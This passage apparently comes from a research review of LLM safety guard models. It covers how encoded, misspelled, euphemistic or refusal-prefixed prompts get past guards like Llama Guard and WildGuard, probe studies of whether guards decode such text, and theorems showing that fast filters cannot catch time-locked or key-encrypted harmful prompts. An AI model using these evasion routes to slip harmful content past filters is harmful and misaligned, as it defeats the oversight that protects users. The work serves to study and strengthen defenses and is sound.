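| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 49.4 | 47.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 60.5 | 47.3 |

The Qwen3Guard results fit the size explanation. The smallest version did almost as well as the largest overall but very badly on encoded prompts. In the other families, the larger guard also did at least as well as the smaller one on encoded prompts, though the difference was sometimes very small.

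None of these scores is good. The two ShieldGemma models had identical scores on the encoded prompts, the reasoning and the replies, which suggests that they flagged everything. A guard that flags everything would score 47.3 if about 31% of the encoded prompts were labelled unsafe. Llama Guard 3 8B was therefore only moderately better than flagging every prompt, and YuFeng-XGuard 8B was barely better.

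That 31% is also surprisingly low, because the encoded prompts came from a collection of risky requests. Most of the labels came from a majority vote among three large language models. If those models failed to decode some requests and labelled them safe, a guard that correctly flagged them as unsafe would be scored as wrong.

Size matters less when the guards come from different developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with about 20 billion parameters, scored 15.2 on the encoded prompts, and the 14-billion-parameter guard Octopus scored zero. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested two guards of nearly the same size with one set of unusual characters, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none. Their checks could not establish what either guard had recovered from the text.

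Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. In two families, the smaller version was more accurate, which appears to be evidence against the idea that larger guards are more accurate. Llama Guard 3 1B classified 59.9% of prompts correctly, compared with 48.4% for the 8B version. ShieldGemma 2B scored 62.4%, compared with 54.7% for the 9B version.

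For Llama Guard, most of the difference comes from how readily each version flags a prompt. The 1B version flagged 57.6% of harmful prompts and 35.9% of harmless ones, a gap of about 22 points. The 8B version flagged 21.8% and 2.7%, a gap of about 19. By this measure, the two were almost equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Flagging more prompts helped the 1B version on this test because nearly two-thirds of the prompts were harmful.

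ShieldGemma 2B still leads on the same measure, 39 points to 28. But its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% when Young changed the wording of the instructions that went with each prompt. That range is much wider than the difference between the two versions.

Young also wrote 145 new prompts, and every guard did worse on these than on prompts from public collections. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that developers had trained their guards on the public test prompts or very similar ones.

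The comparison exaggerates some of the falls, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless and only 7% of the new ones were. Llama Guard 3 8B passes nearly everything, so it scores worse on a set with fewer harmless prompts. If its accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts had matched its accuracy on each kind in the whole test, it would have scored about 27% on the new set, close to its actual 24.8%. Its fall from 51.1% is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of novelty. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation gives about 83%, so the smaller share of harmless prompts does not explain its fall.

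The new prompts were mostly plain-English requests with a business or research pretext. Any of these guards could read the words, so the failures don't show a lack of decoding ability. The guards may have missed the harmful purpose or accepted the pretext. Young's results are a good reason not to assume that a bigger guard is better, but they provide very little evidence about whether a bigger guard would read more codes.

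### Which generators can read the codes

Few studies have tested the same codes on generators of many sizes, so the evidence about what they can read comes from separate experiments.

The difference between small and larger models is clearest for Base64. None of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested could read it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave at least partly harmful answers to about a fifth of harmful Base64 requests, so they must have been able to read some of them. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 Base64 messages. They also recovered between 53 and 55 of 56 messages in hexadecimal, another standard way of writing data.

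Caesar ciphers are harder for language models. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models could not decode ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places. *CipherBank* (2025) reported that advanced models scored only 45.14 on a test of classical ciphers. Those models are several generations old, so the score is a poor guide to what a current generator can do.

The generator may also be unable to read some codes. *Rashid* (2026) enciphered text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish, French and Polish and asked a model to recover the original. The model's attempts were close to random, and for four of the five languages it consistently guessed that the hidden text was English.

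Model size has a different effect with lighter disguises. *FLUKE* (2025) measured how much small changes to the wording of maths problems affected three Llama 3.1 models. Altered spelling had an effect of 10% on the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% on the 70-billion one, and the 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one. Adding negation affected all three much more (22%, 17% and 18%, from smallest to largest), so extra size helped more with altered spelling than with a change in meaning.

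Heavier misspelling can make a medium-sized model fail too. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on maths problems without letting it reason in writing first. The model solved 94.1% of the clean problems, 48.2% with a moderate level of typing errors and 1.1% at the highest level. Solving a problem requires more than reading it, so the model may have understood some of the problems it failed to solve.

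Larger models also learn unfamiliar systems better when trained on them. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained models of different sizes on artificially scrambled languages and found that the larger ones came closer to their performance on natural language. But those models learned the scrambling from training text, whereas a guard may have to handle a code it has never seen.

The gap therefore depends on the generator as well as the guard. It is small when an 8-billion-parameter guard that can't read Base64 is paired with a generator of the same size, which can't read it either. Pairing the same guard with one of the large models that recovered nearly every Base64 message makes the gap almost as wide as it can be. A larger generator can't widen the gap much for homoglyphs, because an 8-billion-parameter model can already read most of the text.

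## Measurements inside the guard: unread, or read and passed

Yang and colleagues improved Llama Guard 3's results by decoding prompts for it, but this did not show whether the guard had already recovered some of the meaning on its own. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for that meaning in the activations of WildGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3.

### A probe and a verdict from the same pass

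The researchers took 100 harmful prompts from a public collection and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. They gave each guard all 200 in plain text and in 19 encodings. Twelve of these were ciphers or standard data formats, two reversed the order of words or letters, and five used unusual or invisible characters. A short line before each encoded prompt named the encoding.

They trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the guard's activations on plain text, then applied it unchanged to the activations on encoded text. If the probe still separates the two groups, the guard has probably recovered some of the content. A probe trained on the encoded prompts would be weaker evidence, because it could learn any difference between the groups, even if the guard had decoded nothing.

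The researchers tried the probe at all 32 layers and at two positions, the end of the request and the end of the whole input, and kept the best of the 64 results. They evaluated it by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They counted an individual prompt as decoded if it scored higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding.

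The guard's verdict came from the same pass, as the probabilities of its "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Crossing the two measurements gives four cells.

| | Guard blocks the harmful prompt | Guard passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | Blocked on content | Decoded but not blocked (decision failure) |
| Probe finds none | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded (decoding failure) |

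Zhang and colleagues put a prompt into a cell only if the probe works on that encoding, and otherwise call the result unmeasured. If they treated a failed measurement as proof that the guard decoded nothing, they would report decoding failures that nobody had observed.

### What each control removed

The probe passed an ordinary significance test on most of the encodings, but adding stricter checks one at a time ruled out nearly all of those results.

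| Check | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Allowing for prompt length | 6 | 7 |
| Allowing for encodings the base model can't read | 4 | 4 |
| Testing on prompts the probe has not seen | 3 | 4 |

The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Length alone separates them with an AUC of 0.65, and encoding a prompt doesn't hide whether it was long. The ordinary test shuffles the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and checks whether the probe does better with the real labels. Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, so a probe could no longer pass by measuring length.

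The researchers next asked the general models behind the guards to write out the encoded prompts in plain text. Llama 3.1 8B could do this for only 7 of the 19 encodings and Mistral 7B for 5. If the guards have the same limits, anything the probe finds in the other encodings must come from something besides decoding. The researchers used the probe's scores on those encodings to set a minimum AUC, which in the final version was 0.707 for Llama Guard and 0.661 for WildGuard.

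This removed the study's most striking result. In one Caesar cipher, the probe had found harmful content in 77 of 100 prompts while Llama Guard blocked none, which made it seem that the guard understood most of the prompts it let through. But Llama 3.1 couldn't read that cipher at all.

The probe could also have memorized individual prompts, since it was trained on the plain version of every prompt it was later tested on in code. The researchers therefore trained it on half of the plain prompts and tested it on the encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. For Llama Guard, one more encoding, a set of wide letters, fell below the minimum of 0.707, scoring 0.706.

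The probe's memory of prompts was a flaw in the measurement, but it also hints that the guard decoded some of the text, because the probe can recognise a coded prompt only if the guard represents it somewhat like the plain version. This memory effect was large for most of the unusual characters and close to zero for the encodings that the base models couldn't read. It was also large for WildGuard on the wide letters, although WildGuard blocked none of those prompts. WildGuard had probably recovered part of that text, even though the probe couldn't reliably detect harm in it.

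The last control tests whether WildGuard reacts to the line that announces the encoding. For letters with added accent marks, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts with the announcement and 45 without it, so the announcement did not cause those blocks. Because it blocked only 25 of 100 harmful encoded prompts, its blocks on that encoding are no evidence that it recognised harm. The researchers dropped the encoding from their results, where it had appeared to contribute 56 prompts that WildGuard decoded and passed.

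### How many prompts the guards read and passed

Three encodings remained for each guard. Reversed word order leaves every word intact, so the researchers treat it as a comparison, not a finding. The ranges in the table show how much the count varied between the random splits. The last column is a quarter of the prompts that the guard passed. Roughly that many would count as decoded if the passed prompts scored no higher than harmless ones, because a quarter of harmless prompts score above the cut-off.

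| Encoding | Guard | Blocked, of 100 harmful | Decoded but passed | A quarter of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Llama Guard 3 | 83 | 8.1 (2–16) | 4.3 |
| Invisible characters | WildGuard | 71 | 6.8 (2–14) | 7.3 |
| Look-alike letters | Llama Guard 3 | 92 | 3.3 (0–8) | 2.0 |
| Look-alike letters | WildGuard | 75 | 4.1 (0–10) | 6.3 |
| Reversed word order | Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 5.0 (0–14) | 8.8 |
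| Reversed word order | WildGuard | 73 | 2.7 (0–8) | 6.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, after controlling for the probe's memory of prompts, decision failures remain for only one encoding, invisible characters. The rate is about 8 per 100 prompts for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard, down from 17 and 23 before the control. They regard the lower figures as minimums because a probe tends to miss some of the content in prompts it hasn't seen.

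The comparison with harmless prompts makes the result look weaker, at least for WildGuard. Its 6.8 is no more than the cut-off would produce if the probe scored the passed prompts like harmless ones. Llama Guard's 8.1 is about twice the corresponding 4.3, so some of its misses probably weren't failures to read, but the range around 8.1 includes 4.3.

A low score doesn't prove that the guard failed to decode a prompt, either. The probe measures signs of harm, so a prompt that the guard decoded but represented as mild would also score low. For both guards, the prompts they passed were less likely than harmful prompts in general to score high enough to count as decoded.

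In plain text, one guard blocked 98 of the same harmful prompts and the other blocked 99, so the encoding or its announcement must account for nearly all of these misses. Both guards date from 2024, and a newer one might read more of the encodings or classify them differently.

Zhang and colleagues also found little sign that the guards react to the mere look of an encoding. In the six rows of the table, at most 1 prompt in 100 counted as blocked without decoding. But that count used a lenient cut-off and a probe that had seen the prompts. With the stricter method, the figure was between 7 and 26 in 100. The false-positive rates are better evidence. When harmless prompts contained invisible characters, Llama Guard's rate rose from 23% to 29%, and WildGuard's fell from 45% to 23%. A guard that flagged text just for looking strange would have flagged many more.

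### Why the cipher misses remain unexplained

Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any cipher or data format, and the number was zero for nearly all of these encodings. The simplest explanation is that the guards couldn't read the encoded prompts. None of the five encodings that Mistral could restate was a cipher, so WildGuard would have had to learn to read ciphers from training on verdicts. Yang and colleagues got better results by decoding prompts first, which suggests that Llama Guard couldn't read the encoded versions either.

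The probe can't confirm this. It detects only information that lies along a direction in the activations, at the positions tested, and is represented much as it would be for plain text. A guard might represent decoded text differently.

Ordinary typing errors can make a probe miss malicious prompts. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three small errors to each message, such as a neighbouring key or the wrong punctuation mark. A simple probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 97.4% of malicious prompts with a false-positive rate of 1% before the errors were added, and 85.4% afterwards. About 95% of a sample of altered prompts kept their meaning, as judged by a language model. If a few typing errors can hide content from a probe when the model still understands it, a cipher could too.

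A probe can find information in the guard's activations that doesn't affect its verdict. To test whether the guard uses that information, researchers would have to remove the direction the probe found and see whether the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues name this as their next experiment but haven't run it.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Generators can represent a prompt as harmful and still accept it, much as a guard might represent harm and still answer "safe". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations at the same two positions that Zhang and colleagues later used. At the end of the request, the activations clustered by whether the prompt was harmful. At the end of the whole input, just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Harmful prompts that the model accepted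 clustered with the other harmful prompts at the first position and with the accepted prompts at the second.

They then changed the activations directly, a method called steering. They gave the model a harmless request, asked whether it could cause harm, and required "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence, because pushing in the refusal direction makes refusing words more likely, and "No" is one of them.

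*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated the comparison on 15 generators and confirmed that the signal at the end of the request depends little on whether a given model will refuse. But the signal predicted harm poorly on reworded prompts. The original method reached a median AUC of 0.62, while a classifier based only on the words in the prompt reached 0.75. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* had described the models' internal representation of harm as more robust than their refusals.

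Probes trained to find harm may therefore be responding partly to alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that such probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. On a different set of prompts, the probes clearly outperformed classifiers that used only the text, so they weren't relying on word counts alone.

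This matters less for whether the guard decoded the message than for whether it understood it. If invisible characters separate the letters of an alarming word, the guard has to put the word back together before a probe can find any trace of it. Even a probe that reacts only to words would then show that the guard had decoded something, though not that it understood what the user wanted.

### Verdicts that follow the wording

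Guards also rely on surface cues in uncoded text. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that the safe prompts in WildGuard's training data were often questions and the harmful ones often commands, so words such as "What" and "How" had become signs of safety. When the researchers gave the guard random, meaningless lists of words typical of harmful prompts, it flagged more of the lists as they grew longer.

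Tasawong and colleagues also added up to 100 words typical of safe prompts to the end of 683 harmful ones. WildGuard's misses rose from about 5 to 20, and those of Nvidia's NemoGuard from about 40 to 135. Most verdicts stayed the same, so keywords were only part of what the guards used. Keywords also helped with correct verdicts. When the researchers reduced the influence of harmful-sounding words, WildGuard wrongly flagged fewer safe prompts, but the share of harmful ones it caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%.

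None of these prompts used coded language, but a guard that depends on keywords is weak against coded language, which replaces those words. The guard might work out what a substitute means and still give it less weight than the plain word.

Refusal wording is another cue, and here the evidence for a decision failure is much stronger. WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) suspected that guards had learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. They added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the 282 replies. Neutral sentences did so for 0.7%. WildGuard had caught only 67.4% of the original replies, so the refusal sentences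 reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 lost 6.4% of the replies, and the 1-billion-parameter version lost 18.1%. Feng and colleagues tested three families of guards at two sizes, and in all three the smaller guard was more vulnerable on average, by 6 to 7 percentage points. Two guards trained on more varied safe replies were hardly affected, so size isn't the only factor.

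The harmful text was readable, and the guards had already judged it correctly. Feng and colleagues also ran a kind of test that is missing for encoded prompts. They identified a small share of each guard's internal components that contributed to the error and switched them off without retraining. Across seven guards, the share of harmful replies that the guards stopped catching when a refusal sentence was added fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The text was the same, so the guards must have recovered enough of its content to judge it. Part of the improvement may come from the altered guards flagging more readily, since they also caught about 5 percentage points more of the unmodified harmful replies, with almost no change in F1.

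Euphemism and indirect wording are harder to classify. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. The generator, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones. Karne set each guard to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then measured the share of harmful requests it flagged.

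| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard 7B | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The generator refused 344 of the requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judging it against the original request, so the generator had evidently understood what the user wanted. The guards passed between 153 and 321 of the 344, and the largest guard passed the fewest.

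These misses don't fit neatly into the four cells. Every word was readable, but the guards passed the text without clearly detecting the harm. Inside both Qwen3Guard and the generator, the signal for harm weakened as the wording became softer. A generator can therefore understand an indirect request well enough to fulfil it without strongly representing it as harmful.

Karne also steered Qwen3Guard by averaging the difference between its activations for the blunt and indirect versions of each request, then adding that average to its activations for indirect requests. With the text unchanged, the guard flagged all of the indirect requests that the generator had answered, up from 26%. An average calculated only from harmless requests worked almost as well, so the guard was responding largely to bluntness rather than harm.

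## Theoretical limits of a filter weaker than the model it protects

A developer might fix the particular faults found in these measurements, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a more general limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no filter that runs much faster than the generator can catch every harmful prompt for every possible generator.

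### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns an input filter that accepts or rejects each prompt. Its developers may send the generator any number of test prompts while training the filter. In use, the filter cannot access the generator's weights or internal calculations.

The filter also has much less running time. If the generator can take t steps, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if t is one million and ε is 0.5, t^ε is 1,000 steps. The theorem establishes that such an ε exists but doesn't give its value.

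A filter could catch every harmful prompt by rejecting everything, so the theorem requires it to accept nearly all harmless ones. The theorem also requires harmless prompts to be varied, because if users could send only ten fixed questions, a filter could check each prompt against a list. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, that harmful requests must be rare among all possible messages of the same length.

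The main cryptographic assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that its maker can produce quickly but anyone else can open only after a long calculation. Using many processors doesn't speed this up much, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

The best-known puzzle, from 1996, uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number r, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times to find

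r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two primes that only the maker knows. If n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver's ten results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut by multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60. Dividing 2^10 (1,024) by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the maker only needs to calculate 2^4, which is 16.

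Factoring 77 is easy, but real puzzles use primes so large that factoring their product is impractical. Nobody has proved that solvers have no other shortcut, so the theorem has to assume there is none. A quantum computer could break this version, but cryptographers have built others on problems they expect to resist quantum computers.

### How the proof works

A language model uses random numbers to choose each token it writes. The proof uses a model that writes prompts imitating those of harmless users, and replaces its random numbers with a locked harmful request, scrambled to look random. The resulting prompt still reads like a harmless one.

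Ball and colleagues then design a generator that recovers the numbers from the prompt, opens the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. It almost never finds a hidden request in an ordinary prompt, so it answers ordinary prompts normally.

A filter that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart could also tell a locked puzzle from random numbers without solving the puzzle. By assumption, no filter that fast can do this, so the filter can do hardly better than guess.

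Letting the filter rewrite prompts doesn't necessarily help. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for edits mild enough that a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in generated text, would survive them.

### Answers that turn out to be harmful later

The result for output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the generator. But it covers only answers whose harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognise.

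One example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The harm might become clear only after a company has followed the plan. In the proof, the harmful content is hidden in a puzzle inside the answer. Solving the puzzle takes more time than the filter has, but someone outside the system can eventually solve it.

This is nearly the opposite of a coded request that gets an answer in plain words. GPT-4o's replies to code-wrapped prompts were easier for guards to judge than the prompts were, so the theorem is not an argument against checking such replies.

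### What the theorem says about real filters

The theorem shows that there is a generator for which fast filters fail, but not that the models now in use are such generators. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the generator in the proof is a new system built around an ordinary model, and that the result doesn't rule out filters for a fixed, honestly trained model.

Ball and colleagues accept that their generator's behaviour may look contrived, but argue that weaknesses which seemed purely theoretical have led to real losses before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds that an outside body may have to filter models whose internals it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for all of them. This is a good argument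 against a regulator relying on one universal filter, but a weaker one against a developer building a guard for its own generator, because that guard has to work for only one model.

The theorem also doesn't predict how often a filter will fail. Coded spellings such as "seggs" don't use time-lock puzzles, so a filter could recognize every code in common use and still fail in the theorem's worst case.

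It is also unclear how much running times differ in practice. Ball and colleagues illustrate the difference with parameter counts, which are much lower for guards than for leading generators. But the puzzle requires sequential steps, and parameter counts are a poor measure of those. A guard that gives an immediate verdict takes few of these steps, while a generator that reasons in writing takes more with every token. The difference may therefore be larger than the parameter counts suggest, though a small guard that reasons before its verdict would reduce it.

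The 2026 version includes a small experiment in which simple ciphers generally helped harmful prompts get past two small guards. The result only weakly supports the theory, although Ball and colleagues treat it as practical evidence. An ordinary program can undo a Caesar cipher in a fraction of a second, so the guards were limited more by the lack of a decoding method than by time. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have since shown that the difference in computation matters in deployed systems.

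A filter that refuses any prompt it can't read would stop many of the codes in these experiments, since most ciphers look nothing like ordinary writing. The theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, but refusing unreadable prompts can't provide a guarantee, because the prompts in the proof read as ordinary text.

Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a more hopeful result, from 2020, for classifiers that may abstain. The classifier abstains if it finds two rules that fit all its training examples but disagree about the new input. With enough examples, it rarely abstains on normal inputs, and it nearly always either abstains or answers correctly on hostile ones. This works only if the correct rule is among those the classifier can choose from. A fast filter can't meet that condition for time-locked prompts, because no fast rule labels them correctly.

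### Safety training that covers fewer forms of input

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied refusals by generators themselves, offers an earlier explanation for why encoded prompts succeed. A generator's general training covers a wide variety of text, including codes and data formats, but the later safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests covers much less. The model may therefore learn to follow requests in an unusual form without learning to refuse the harmful ones. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation.

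Wei and colleagues tested their explanation with 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of them in plain text and to 34% in one of the Base64 tests, where it refused the rest. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% in the same Base64 test, but mainly because it didn't understand the requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 was therefore more vulnerable because it could read more of the encoded text. The test was indirect because the models' developers hadn't published the safety training data, and both models are now old.

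The same mismatch could occur inside a guard. If the general model it was built from can interpret a code that was missing from the guard's verdict training, the guard might work out what a message means and still pass it, which would be a decision failure.

Wei and colleagues propose safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They argue that a filter that can't decode Base64 can't reliably flag harmful requests written in it. Making models larger won't solve the problem by itself, they argue, because safety training must also cover the new forms of input that larger models can understand.

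A guard has to match the generator only at reading disguised requests, which is a small part of what the generator can do. The Base64 example doesn't show that the guard must be as large as the generator, because the software that Yang and colleagues put in front of Llama Guard decoded Base64 almost instantly.

Codes that nobody has listed are a harder problem. Wei and colleagues point out that new abilities are difficult to predict, and some of the disguises in their tests came from the generators. Developers can't write decoders for forms of input they haven't thought of, so a guard with broad abilities has an advantage against unlisted codes.

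Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. Their theorem supports only part of this. It shows that a much faster filter can't guarantee safety for every generator, but it doesn't show that an equally powerful filter could. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that hostile users might design prompts to fool an equally powerful filter too.

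### Judging an answer by its meaning

Some limits on filters don't depend on their speed. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with programs that a generator might write. For example, a program might search for a number with a certain property and erase the disk if it finds one. To know whether the program is harmful, a filter has to know whether the search will ever succeed. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can answer this kind of question correctly for every program.

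The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second argument that covers such answers. They reason that if a text is forbidden, an encoded version should also be forbidden when the recipient can decode it.

For any harmless answer, such as a soup recipe, some reversible code turns a forbidden text of similar length into exactly that answer. If the user might know the code and the generator can apply it, the filter has to forbid the answer. The filter must therefore forbid everything or allow everything.

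The logic is valid, but a user would have trouble exploiting it. Anyone who designs a code to turn a particular forbidden text into a soup recipe must already have that text. In a later version, *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) recognise that users would normally need a general code that works on answers they haven't seen. The output of a simple general cipher usually looks like gibberish, which is a warning sign. Unless the generator already knows the code, the user must also explain it in the prompt, where an input guard could detect the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues don't extend this second argument to input filters.

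Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text of any length, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. A list of banned spellings meets this condition. Instagram's ban on certain hashtags was such a list, and a filter could enforce it perfectly, but users got around it by changing the spelling.

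If outputs have a maximum length, any fixed set of forbidden texts is finite, so a perfect filter for it exists in principle. This doesn't contradict Glukhov and colleagues, because their rule depends on what the recipient can decode. Coded language raises the same difficulty, since only some readers know that "grape" can mean "rape".

These results don't show that errors must be common, either. A finite list can cover 99% of the outputs a model is likely to produce. A filter that had the right verdict for everything on the list and blocked everything else would never pass a forbidden output and would wrongly block less than 1% of outputs. Nobody could compile such a list in practice, but its existence proves that the theorem sets no minimum average error.

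Low average error may still be a poor measure of risk. If one use in 10,000 comes from a hostile user who succeeds half the time, the expected loss per use is at least 1/20,000 of the harm from one success, no matter how well the filter handles other users.

Even a filter that understood every answer could miss harm that comes from combining answers, none of which has a hidden meaning. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues argue that people can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. They conclude that evaluations should consider what an answer helps someone to infer, and that proper defences will make models less useful to ordinary users.

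### Too little computation or too little knowledge

A filter may miss a message's meaning because it can't do enough computation or because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The theorem about fast filters concerns computation, but most coded language on social platforms depends on knowledge.

| Message | What a guard needs to read it | Does more running time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 or a Caesar cipher | A simple rule and a short calculation | Very little, once the guard has the rule |
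| A slang term | The meaning of the term | Only if the guard can guess from context |
| An unfamiliar language | Training on that language | Very little |
| A time-lock puzzle | A long calculation, or the maker's secret primes | Yes |
| A message locked with a secret key | The key | Not within any practical time |

The last row covers another version of the theorem, in which the user and the generator share a secret key. Ball and colleagues prove that in this setting, even filters with far more running time fail to recognise the harmful prompts. Making the guard as large as the generator wouldn't help, because the guard wouldn't have the key.

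Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), who give the case of an unfamiliar language in *Jailbreak Paradox*, argue that a weaker model can never detect every successful attempt to get round a stronger model's safeguards. By "weaker" they mean no better at any task and worse at one or more. Their proof assumes that a model worse at some task will miss attacks that involve it. But it won't necessarily miss them, since a filter might write worse Tamil than the model it protects and still recognise a harmful request in Tamil.

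Their small experiment is more useful for separating the effects of knowledge and size. It compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with Tamil-Llama, the same model after further training on Tamil, and with GPT-4o. On a general test in Tamil, Llama 2 scored 22.7 out of 100, Tamil-Llama 51.2 and GPT-4o 88.2. Of nine replies to disguised requests in Tamil, Llama 2 judged none correctly, Tamil-Llama two and GPT-4o seven. After training on Tamil, the small model still understood much less than GPT-4o.

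A new slang term takes much less learning than a language. Once a guard has learned that "panini" means "pandemic", it can interpret the word with almost no extra computation, so the theorem doesn't imply that a small guard must miss it. Extra computation doesn't always help large models with such codes either. GPT-4o did worse on disguised Chinese insults when Guo and colleagues made it reason step by step, so too little computation was probably not its main problem.

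A guard trained more recently than the much larger model it protects could even recognize a new term that the larger model does not.

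## Trials that decode a message before judging it

The impossibility theorem concerns filters that run much faster than the generator. A developer can give up some of that speed and use a capable model as a decoder. The decoder restates each message in plain words, and a guard judges the restatement. If the guard finds nothing wrong, the generator answers the original message. In some designs, the guard also judges the original message, and the system blocks it if the guard flags either text.

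When the generator also decodes the message, the decoder should be able to read any code the generator can, so in principle the comprehension gap disappears. But a model that can restate a message could also judge it, and some earlier designs work this way. *SelfDefend* (2024) asks one model to summarise the true intent of a request and then judge its own summary. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) infers a plainer request from the generator's first reply and checks whether the generator refuses it. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains the generator to work out the intent before it replies. A separate guard is mainly useful if the developer wants verdicts to follow rules that the generator doesn't apply reliably.

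### Fixed rules as a cheaper decoder

Ordinary software can undo many disguises without a language model. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, takes typical steps. It replaces look-alike letters, converts curly quotation marks and similar variants to plain ones, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces. Replacing look-alikes requires a separate table because, as *Data interference* (2025) explains, Unicode, the standard that numbers characters, treats them as different characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* applies these steps only when the detector is in use, because cleaning the training texts too would remove the disguised examples it learns from.

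Leetspeak is harder to reverse, since digits also have ordinary uses. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for game chat, replaces 1 with "i", 3 with "e", 4 with "a" and so on. This turns "p1zz4" into "pizza", but it would also turn "1ol" into "iol" and damage real numbers. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, protects numbers and web addresses before it reverses leetspeak. In its tests, six kinds of alteration changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions, and the rules reduced this to 3.0%. The share fell from 5.5% to 0 for look-alike letters and from 7.1% to 2.4% for leetspeak. The developers made the alterations themselves, so the rules probably fitted these disguises better than they would fit users' own.

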